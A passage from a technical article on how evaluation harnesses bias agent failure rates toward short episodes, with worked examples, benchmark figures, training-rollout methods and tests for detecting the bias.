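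Suppose an evaluator starts all 1,368 episodes at once and reads the score after every episode that ends early has finished, but before any other episode reaches its step limit. The interim failure rate is 58%, and the final rate is 46%. For Seed-2.1-Pro alone, the interim rate is 52% (122 of 234). If 24% of its long episodes fail, as in the pooled data, its final rate is about 43%. A real interim score would mix episodes that end early with episodes that reach their limit, because the limits range from 16 to 150 steps and some long episodes would finish before short ones from other games.

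The error is smaller when few tasks run at a time, because fewer results are missing. If 200 tasks have finished and 20 are still running, all of which will reach the step limit, the pooled figures give an interim rate of 47.7% instead of 45.6%.

An interim score also depends on the order of the task list. The four models passed every episode of the games Taxi and CliffWalking and failed every episode of Leaper and Dodgeball. If the list groups tasks by game, the interim score mostly reflects whichever games come first. Shuffling the list prevents this, but the score still leaves out the slow tasks. Episodes of all four games average fewer than 18 steps, so they would be among the first to finish in any order.

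### Time limits measured by the clock

Dividing successes by the total number of tasks avoids the first-to-finish problem, because unfinished tasks count as not yet solved. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plots this share minute by minute for 15 models. In its 85 tasks, agents have one hour per attempt to repair or complete scientific simulation code. The table shows the share of tasks solved by three of the models.

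| Time since the start of the attempt | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 55.3% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| 60 minutes | 67.1% | 63.1% | 64.6% |

At ten minutes Astra led Fable by 49.6% to 25.9%, but Fable overtook it at about 31 minutes. These figures come from the one-hour attempts, not from separate tests with shorter limits. An agent that knew it had only ten minutes might work differently.

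The curves also suggest that a busy machine could affect scores under a clock limit, because agents get less done in the same time. Tasks that share processors slow one another down when they compile code or run simulations, and calls to the model can queue at the provider. A step limit allows the same number of actions however slow the machine is.

If load made every attempt take twice as long, agents would do only 30 minutes' worth of work in an hour, and Fable's four-point lead would disappear. If attempts took three times as long, the 20-minute row would apply and Astra would lead by about six points. The slowdown would hurt Qwen3.8 Max's results more. It gained 30.2 points after the first 20 minutes and finished below 40%, so at least three quarters of its successes came later.

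This calculation assumes that load slows all attempts equally and that agents don't adapt. No one seems to have published scores for the same agents at different levels of concurrency, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Geng and colleagues do warn that differences in how fast providers serve their models limit fine-grained rankings.

Failures also differ in length between models. Qwen ran out of time in 37.3% of attempts, and its failures lasted 48.5 minutes on average. Haiku never ran out of time, and its failures averaged 7.7 minutes. An evaluator who compared only the finished attempts after half an hour would see nearly all of Haiku's failures but few of Qwen's.

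With a step limit, the score no longer depends on machine speed, but it still depends on the limit chosen. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested a plain web agent on tasks from four websites. Raising its limit from 10 to 15 steps increased the success rate by 8.4 points on shop administration tasks and by 1.4 to 3.3 points on the other three sites.

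### Rules for infrastructure errors

A crashed container or an outage at the model's provider can leave a task without a valid result. Evaluators disagree about how to handle such tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, score a crashed run as zero and keep it in the average. Under this rule, even a few crashes can matter. In their baseline test, three models each attempt 89 command-line tasks twice, for a total of 534 attempts. Six crashes in attempts that would have succeeded would lower the average by 1.1 points, as much as the agents gained from revising their answers without test results.

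Scoring crashes as failures also raises the measured failure rate more for slow agents. Astra averaged 9.4 minutes per scientific task, and Fable averaged 16.8. If a container had a 0.1% chance of crashing in each minute, crashes would end about 0.9% of Astra's attempts and about 1.7% of Fable's.

Geng and colleagues exclude infrastructure errors from the denominator but count timeouts as failures. The excluded errors include faults in the scoring program and runs that exhausted the computer's memory. Running out of memory is hard to classify because the agent may have started too large a simulation, or another task may have been using the same machine.

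Excluding cut-off episodes can itself favour short ones. In *V-ICAL Bench*, the conversation grows with every step, and an episode stops if the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can accept. This happened to Qwen3-VL-235B in 247 of 342 episodes, partly because its provider set a low limit. These episodes count in the benchmark's results, and the model's pass rate was 5%, compared with 14% for random play. Excluding them would leave the 95 episodes that ended before the text limit, which are probably shorter than average. Neither approach would show how well the model plays when the whole conversation fits within the limit.

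A harness can sometimes recover from a failed model call before it ends the episode. V-ICAL's harness retries a failed call up to three times, waiting longer after each attempt. The wait doesn't use up the agent's budget, which is counted in steps. None of the four leading models' 1,368 episodes ended with a provider error. If the budget were a time limit, the harness would have to stop the clock during each wait to be equally fair.

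Hajimiri and colleagues rerun the whole task when they find that the network or the browser caused a failure, but such failures are difficult to tell from ordinary ones. On their shopping tasks, the plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 47.8% of attempts, but it solved 54.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs. An evaluator who suspected the website was at fault and reran every failure up to twice would report 54.0%.

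### Agents that keep memory between tasks

Some agents save lessons from earlier tasks and use them in later ones. Hajimiri and colleagues tested three such scaffolds, which store written workflows, short programs or reasoning strategies. Such an agent has to do its tasks in order, whereas N workers can run the tasks up to N times faster for an agent that doesn't save lessons.

The stored lessons also make reruns harder. If a browser crashes during task 40 and the evaluator reruns that task after the list is complete, tasks 41 onwards have already run without anything the agent might have learned from task 40. Replacing one result doesn't correct the later ones, so to fully fix the problem the evaluator has to repeat everything from task 40. Hajimiri and colleagues therefore reran affected tasks before the agent moved on.

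In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) study agents that solve up to 40 tasks in one continuous session. The researchers replay a task after an infrastructure failure so that the failed attempt doesn't affect later tasks. The harness has to restore the conversation and files to their state before the attempt, because an agent may reuse whatever the attempt left behind.

One agent wrote a script that listed a user's contacts but stopped at 130, and later tasks reused it. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed cut-off like this and 86.7% with scripts that checked for missing entries. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap. A half-written script left by a crashed attempt could also make later tasks fail if they reuse it.

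State leaked between episodes by accident in the robot benchmark EVT-Bench, but Froger and colleagues carry it over deliberately in continuous sessions and compare the results with each model's results on the same tasks in fresh sessions. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored an average of 5.9 points lower in continuous sessions, while the average for Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 points of its fresh-session result and the average for GPT-5.4 within 0.3.

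Separate sessions can still run in parallel. The 420 programming tasks in the study form 11 sequences, one for each code repository. If all 11 start together, an interim score covers mostly tasks from early in each session, when the agent has little history. Problems that appear only later can therefore be left out of the score, even if every task takes the same time.

Tasks in one session also share their history, so their outcomes may be correlated. With an average of 38 tasks per sequence and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance formula given earlier for repeated episodes in one copy gives a factor of about 2.9. The 420 tasks would then provide as much information as about 150 independent ones. Froger and colleagues account for this by resampling whole sequences when they calculate confidence intervals.

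### Training on responses of different lengths

Unequal response lengths also slow reinforcement learning for language models. At each training step, the model writes many responses, and the algorithm scores them and uses the scores to update the model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *APRIL* that writing the responses typically takes over 90% of the training time. More than half of the responses they sampled ended within a few thousand tokens (pieces of words), but a few came close to the limit of 32,768. In ordinary training, many processors sit idle until the longest response is complete.

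The obvious shortcut of requesting more responses than needed and keeping the first to finish is another case of the first-to-finish rule. It would tend to remove problems that need long reasoning from the training data.

APRIL, short for Active Partial Rollouts, avoids this by saving the unfinished responses:

1. The system requests eight responses to each of 64 problems, or 512 in total.
2. When 256 responses have finished, it stops the others and saves their text.
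3. It updates the model using finished responses.
4. At the next step, it continues the saved responses before starting new ones.

A refinement of the method holds each finished response until all eight responses to the problem are complete, because the algorithm scores them relative to one another.

The first batch still favours short responses, but the imbalance doesn't build up. About 256 responses are waiting at any time, which is only about 1% of the roughly 25,600 that training has used after 100 steps. A long window reduces the bias in an evaluation for the same reason.

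The drawback is that a long response may begin under one version of the model and end under another. About 40% of the tokens in a typical later step came from responses carried over from earlier steps, although no response spanned more than five successive versions. Zhou and colleagues measured 24% to 44% more tokens per second than in ordinary training when they used the training algorithm GRPO, and 8% to 11% more when they used another algorithm, DAPO. Accuracy on a mathematics test usually followed almost the same curve as in ordinary training and sometimes ended 7% to 8% higher.

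A response cannot continue once it has used up its whole budget. The training algorithm then needs a rule for responses with no final answer, and scoring them as failures can teach the model to be brief. Geng and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model to repair scientific code, with at most 50 turns per attempt. Their algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If four of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the other four get 0, the average is 0.5 and each failed attempt gets −0.5. An attempt that ran out of budget gets the same penalty as a wrong repair, and the penalty applies to every token the model wrote in it.

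The model responded by writing less per turn, so it took more turns and hit the turn limit more often. Geng and colleagues then kept the zeros in the group average but stopped training on the text of attempts that had run out of budget.

| | Cut-off attempts penalised | Cut-off attempts left out of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | rose from 0.34 to 0.57, then fell to 0.08 | rose from 0.49 to 0.91 |
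| Tokens per turn | fell from 1,125 to 327 | 1,095 at the start, 1,165 at the end |
| Turns per attempt | rose from 34.9 to 49.5 | fell from 32.2 to 24.1 |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | rose from 29% to 39% | fell from 28.9% to 2.3% |

The table compares only two runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. The revised rule may also still favour short attempts somewhat, because the model learns only from attempts that finish within the budget. Attempts did become shorter under this rule, but the rise in reward suggests that the model was finishing repairs sooner rather than giving up.

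## How to test an evaluation harness for this bias

A developer can look for this bias without reading the harness's code. The quickest test needs neither a robot nor a trained policy.

### An artificial environment with a known failure rate

The environment can be a few lines of code that ignore the agent's actions and decide at each reset how the episode will end:

```
on reset:
    steps = 0
    will_fail = (a random number from 0 to 1 is below 0.5)

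on step:
    steps += 1
    if will_fail and steps == 10: end the episode as a failure
    if not will_fail and steps == 100: end the episode as a success
```

A second version swaps the two lengths, so successes come at step 10 and failures at step 100. The table gives the expected failure rate with 1,000 copies. Each run requests 1,000 episodes, except under the fixed-window rule, which uses a window of 150 steps.

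| Counting rule | Failures end first | Successes end first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 50% | 50% |
| First-to-finish | about 98% | about 2% |
| Fixed window | about 66% | about 34% |

With a fixed quota, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so one run is enough to tell the rules apart. The test is this sensitive because the true rate is 50%. At the running example's 10%, the first-to-finish rule would return 11% for the same request, which is only about one standard error too high, so a harness using that rule would probably pass.

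In the second version, failed episodes should end with the truncation flag, as they do in many manipulation tasks. A harness that drops truncated episodes will then report no failures.

The recorded lengths should be exactly 10 and 100. If they are 11 and 101 from each copy's second episode onwards, the harness is probably counting the extra call that next-step auto-reset uses to restart.

### The same policy in one copy and in many

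The next test uses the real policy and task. With only one copy, the first-to-finish rule is equivalent to a fixed quota, so running a set number of episodes on one copy gives a reference failure rate.

A sound harness should give the same failure rate with many copies as with one, within sampling error. If the true rate is 10% and each run has 500 episodes, the difference between the two runs has a standard error of 1.9 points and should exceed 3.7 points only about one time in twenty. In the running example, where failures come at step 10 and successes at step 100, the first-to-finish rule with 1,000 copies gives 22%, which is 12 points above the true rate.

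One-copy runs can be slow. Larchenko and colleagues estimated that their 500 household episodes would take about ten days on one machine. *vla-eval* (2026), a paper on a harness for robot policies, reports that 2,000 LIBERO episodes took about 14 hours run one after another and 18 minutes split across 50 containers. At the one-at-a-time speed, a reference run of 500 episodes would take about three and a half hours. If that is too long, the developer can compare 1,000 copies with ten instead of one. In the running example, the first-to-finish rule had almost no bias with ten copies.

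Individual episodes may still end differently in the two runs. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, its simulations of rigid bodies repeat exactly on the same hardware with the same software version, but rounding can change the results on other hardware. The physics engine does not guarantee exact repeats for cloth and other soft materials, even on the same hardware. Both runs should therefore use the same machine, and the developer should compare the failure rates rather than individual outcomes.

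A large gap may come from a bias toward short episodes or from the copies affecting one another, for example through a policy that normalises its inputs over the batch. The episode counts help to distinguish these causes.

### Episode counts for each copy

For every scored episode, the harness should record which environment copy ran it and its position in that copy's sequence of episodes. If each copy has a fixed quota, the developer can work out the correct counts before the run. With ten episodes and four copies, Stable-Baselines3 should score 2, 2, 3 and 3 episodes from the copies every time.

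The counts have to match exactly, because a biased harness can produce counts that nearly match. Suppose a developer requests 500 episodes from 1,000 copies of the running example.

| Episodes scored from a copy | Copies under a fixed quota | Copies under the first-to-finish rule, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 511 |
| One | 500 | 479 |
| Two or more | 0 | 10 |

The measured failure rate is more than twice the true one, even though only about ten copies have a count that a quota would rule out. The larger problem is that successful copies are less likely than failed ones to have a count of one.

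An episode's place in the sequence matters too. In the earlier example, the evaluator who waits until step 20,000 and scores the episodes in progress also gets one episode per copy, but each is roughly the 220th in its copy instead of the first.

If the evaluation has a fixed list of starting states, the developer can also count how often each one appears in the results. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a study of robot policies, every policy runs once from each of the 500 standard starting states in a LIBERO task suite, so a missing or repeated state would reveal a fault immediately.

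Gymnasium's statistics wrapper, `RecordEpisodeStatistics`, marks which copies have just finished an episode, so a harness can build these counts as it runs. The wrapper also keeps queues of recent returns (an episode's return is its total reward) and lengths, but by default they hold only the last 100 episodes, according to Gymnasium's *Wrappers*. In the running example, the queues would hold 100 successes and no failures after first-episode scoring, because the successes finish last.

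### Failure rates by finishing order and starting order

The developer can sort the scored episodes by when they finished, split them into tenths and calculate each tenth's failure rate. With first-episode scoring, the episodes in the first tenth of the running example are all failures and those in the other nine are all successes. This is the correct result for a task where failures end early, and it shows that the counting rule matters for this policy. If the failure rate is similar across the tenths, finishing order has little to do with the outcome, and a biased rule would distort the measured failure rate less.

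Sorting the scored episodes by start time is a better test of the harness, because under a sound rule the failure rate should not change with start time. With 500 episodes under the first-to-finish rule, about 489 of the scored episodes started at step 0, and 20% of them failed. The other 11 or so started later, and all of them failed.

When each copy runs a quota of five episodes, the failure rate should be about the same for the copies' first, second, third, fourth and fifth episodes. With 1,000 copies and a true failure rate of 10%, each of these five rates should usually fall within two percentage points of 10%. This comparison can also reveal step counters that start at random values, because they shorten only each copy's first episode.

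### Rescoring a saved log

Developers can also test an old evaluation from its log by scoring only each copy's first episode and comparing the result with the reported rate.

Take an invented log from six robots that walk to a goal. The harness stopped at the eighth finish.

| Finished at step | Copy | Index within the copy | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 12 | fall |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 | fall |
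| 27 | 3 | 1 | 15 | fall |
| 41 | 5 | 1 | 21 | fall |
| 58 | 5 | 2 | 17 | fall |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 80 | goal |
| 84 | 2 | 0 | 84 | goal |
| 88 | 4 | 0 | 88 | goal |

The harness reports five falls in eight episodes, or 62.5%. Two of the five rows with index 0 are falls, which gives 40%. But the log has no row for copy 6, which was still on its first episode at step 88. The failure rate for first episodes is therefore 33% (two of six) if that robot reached the goal, or 50% (three of six) if it fell. The reported 62.5% is higher than either. Six episodes are far too few to estimate the true failure rate, but the same method works for thousands.

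Stable-Baselines3's Monitor wrapper can write such a log for each copy. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.monitor* shows that each row contains the episode's total reward, length and finishing time, but contains the outcome only if the user names that field in `info_keywords`. If the outcome is missing, the episode's length may be enough to infer it. In Gymnasium's Humanoid, for example, an episode shorter than 1,000 steps ended in a fall.

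The function `load_results` merges the log files and sorts the episodes by finishing time. It keeps each row's position within its original file in a column called `index`, so a developer can select each file's first episode by filtering for rows where `index` is 0. The function silently skips files with no finished episodes, so the developer should check that the number of selected rows equals the number of copies. A shortfall means that some first episodes never finished.

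If the harness used a quota of one, rescoring should reproduce the reported rate exactly. With a quota of five, 1,000 copies and a true rate of 10%, the reported and rescored rates should be within 1.7 percentage points of each other about 95% of the time. In the running example with a 150-step window, rescoring lowers the failure rate from 18.2% to the correct 10% without any new simulation.

### The missing step in Gymnasium 1.3

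Rescoring relies on a correct log. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) found a case where the log was wrong. They used an artificial environment in which the reward at each step equals the step number and every episode terminates at step 5, so every episode has a return of 15 and a length of 5. They ran three episodes in each of two copies of the environment and read the results from `RecordEpisodeStatistics` in Gymnasium 1.3.0, released in April 2026.

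| Auto-reset mode | Each copy's first episode | Each copy's second and third episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step | return 15, length 5 | return 15, length 5 |
| Same-step | return 15, length 5 | return 14, length 4 |

Under same-step auto-reset, every episode after the first in each environment copy was missing its first reward and was recorded as one step too short. This is probably because the counter ignores the call after an episode ends, which is safe in next-step mode but skips a real step in same-step mode.

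Gymnasium 1.4.0 fixed the fault. Compatibility tables would not have revealed the fault, since Towers had listed the wrapper as supporting all three modes in version 1.1. Stable-Baselines3's monitors and Gymnasium's separate wrapper for single environments gave the right figures on the same test.

The fault could badly distort a failure rate calculated from episode lengths, though it didn't change how any episode ended. Suppose a walking robot falls in 10% of episodes and otherwise reaches a limit of 1,000 steps, and the evaluator counts every episode shorter than 1,000 steps as a fall. After each copy's first episode, the wrapper records successes as 999 steps long. With a quota of five episodes per copy, the last four always count as falls, and the measured rate is 82%.

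Scoring only each copy's first episode would have avoided the error, because the wrapper recorded those episodes correctly. It would also have hidden the fault, since nobody would have looked at the later episodes. A test of the log therefore needs at least two episodes from each copy, even if the real evaluation will score only the first.

### What PlugRL's checks caught

Gou and Lu found the Gymnasium fault while building PlugRL, software that connects a training program to environments in other processes or on other machines. They wanted to know which checks would detect a value that changed in transit between the program and an environment.

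They trained policies on four simulated tasks and deliberately introduced up to 23 kinds of fault into the exchange. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, the previous step's value or another copy's value. Others added a false episode end, omitted a real one, or reported a time limit as a termination. Each fault affected a single value, a set share of the values or all of them. Two more faults changed only the training program's log, dropping each episode's first reward or counting its length one step short, as Gymnasium had.

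| Check | What it compares | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement threshold | the rise in logged return with a minimum set in advance | at most 10% of runs with up to a tenth of values wrong, and 33% to 48% with every value wrong |
| Comparison with other seeds | the final logged return with ten fault-free runs | at most 21% of runs, unless every value was wrong |
| Episode record at the environment | the number, lengths and returns of episodes with the training log | both log faults, and faults that clearly changed a reward, an episode end or some of the steps |
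| Step ledger | what each side sent and received at every step | every fault in the exchange, in all 585 runs where Gou and Lu kept a ledger |

Learning curves are weak evidence because training is noisy. On Pendulum, where the task is to swing up a pole, one wrong value changed the final return by a median of 15 points, while changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 11 points.

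Gou and Lu also ran every finished policy for 50 episodes in a fresh environment without the fault. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both learning-curve checks, 723 also passed this check, producing policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. A good final score therefore doesn't show that the logged figures are right. In the most extreme case, with every reward set to zero, the logged return on Pendulum was a perfect 0, while the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

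The step ledger catches these faults by design, because each one makes the two records differ. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault, and it added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum. The experiments cover only four simulated tasks, one learning algorithm and three seeds, so faults may do more damage to policies in other settings.

An episode record kept at the environment can reveal length bias because it includes the finished episodes that the harness left out. A step ledger cannot, because under the first-to-finish rule the environment and the harness can agree on every step while the harness scores the wrong episodes. The episode record should also include each episode's outcome and both end flags. Gou and Lu compared only counts, lengths and returns, so they missed time limits that were sent as terminations.

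Neither record can be used to detect a mistake in the environment itself. For instance, the fall check in VLA-Arena would have produced the same false falls in both records.

### What to report

Readers can judge a failure rate only if they know how the evaluator counted episodes. For the running example with first-episode scoring, a short statement is enough:

> The test ran 1,000 copies and counted the first episode of each. Every episode finished before the 200-step time limit, and none were lost. 100 episodes failed, all at step 10, and 900 succeeded, all at step 100.

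The number of copies should be reported with the counting rule, because 500 episodes from one copy and the first 500 to finish among 1,000 copies can give very different rates. The rule should also cover the starting states. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of robot memory, gives its starting seed and the number of episodes per task (50) so that others can check a reproduction. It also counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the goal at any step, even if it later undoes its work.

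The time limit should be stated in steps, along with the control frequency. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* lists limits of 280 to 520 steps for its LIBERO suites, or 14 to 26 seconds at 20 steps per second.

The evaluator should state how unfinished and lost episodes are handled and report how many there were of each. Liu and colleagues count time-outs as failures and retry an episode up to twice after an infrastructure failure. They also disclose that they have no record of the random seeds, so readers know not to expect an exact repeat.

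The report should also give the average lengths of successes and failures. If the evaluator used a long fixed window, readers can then estimate the bias with the long-window formula.
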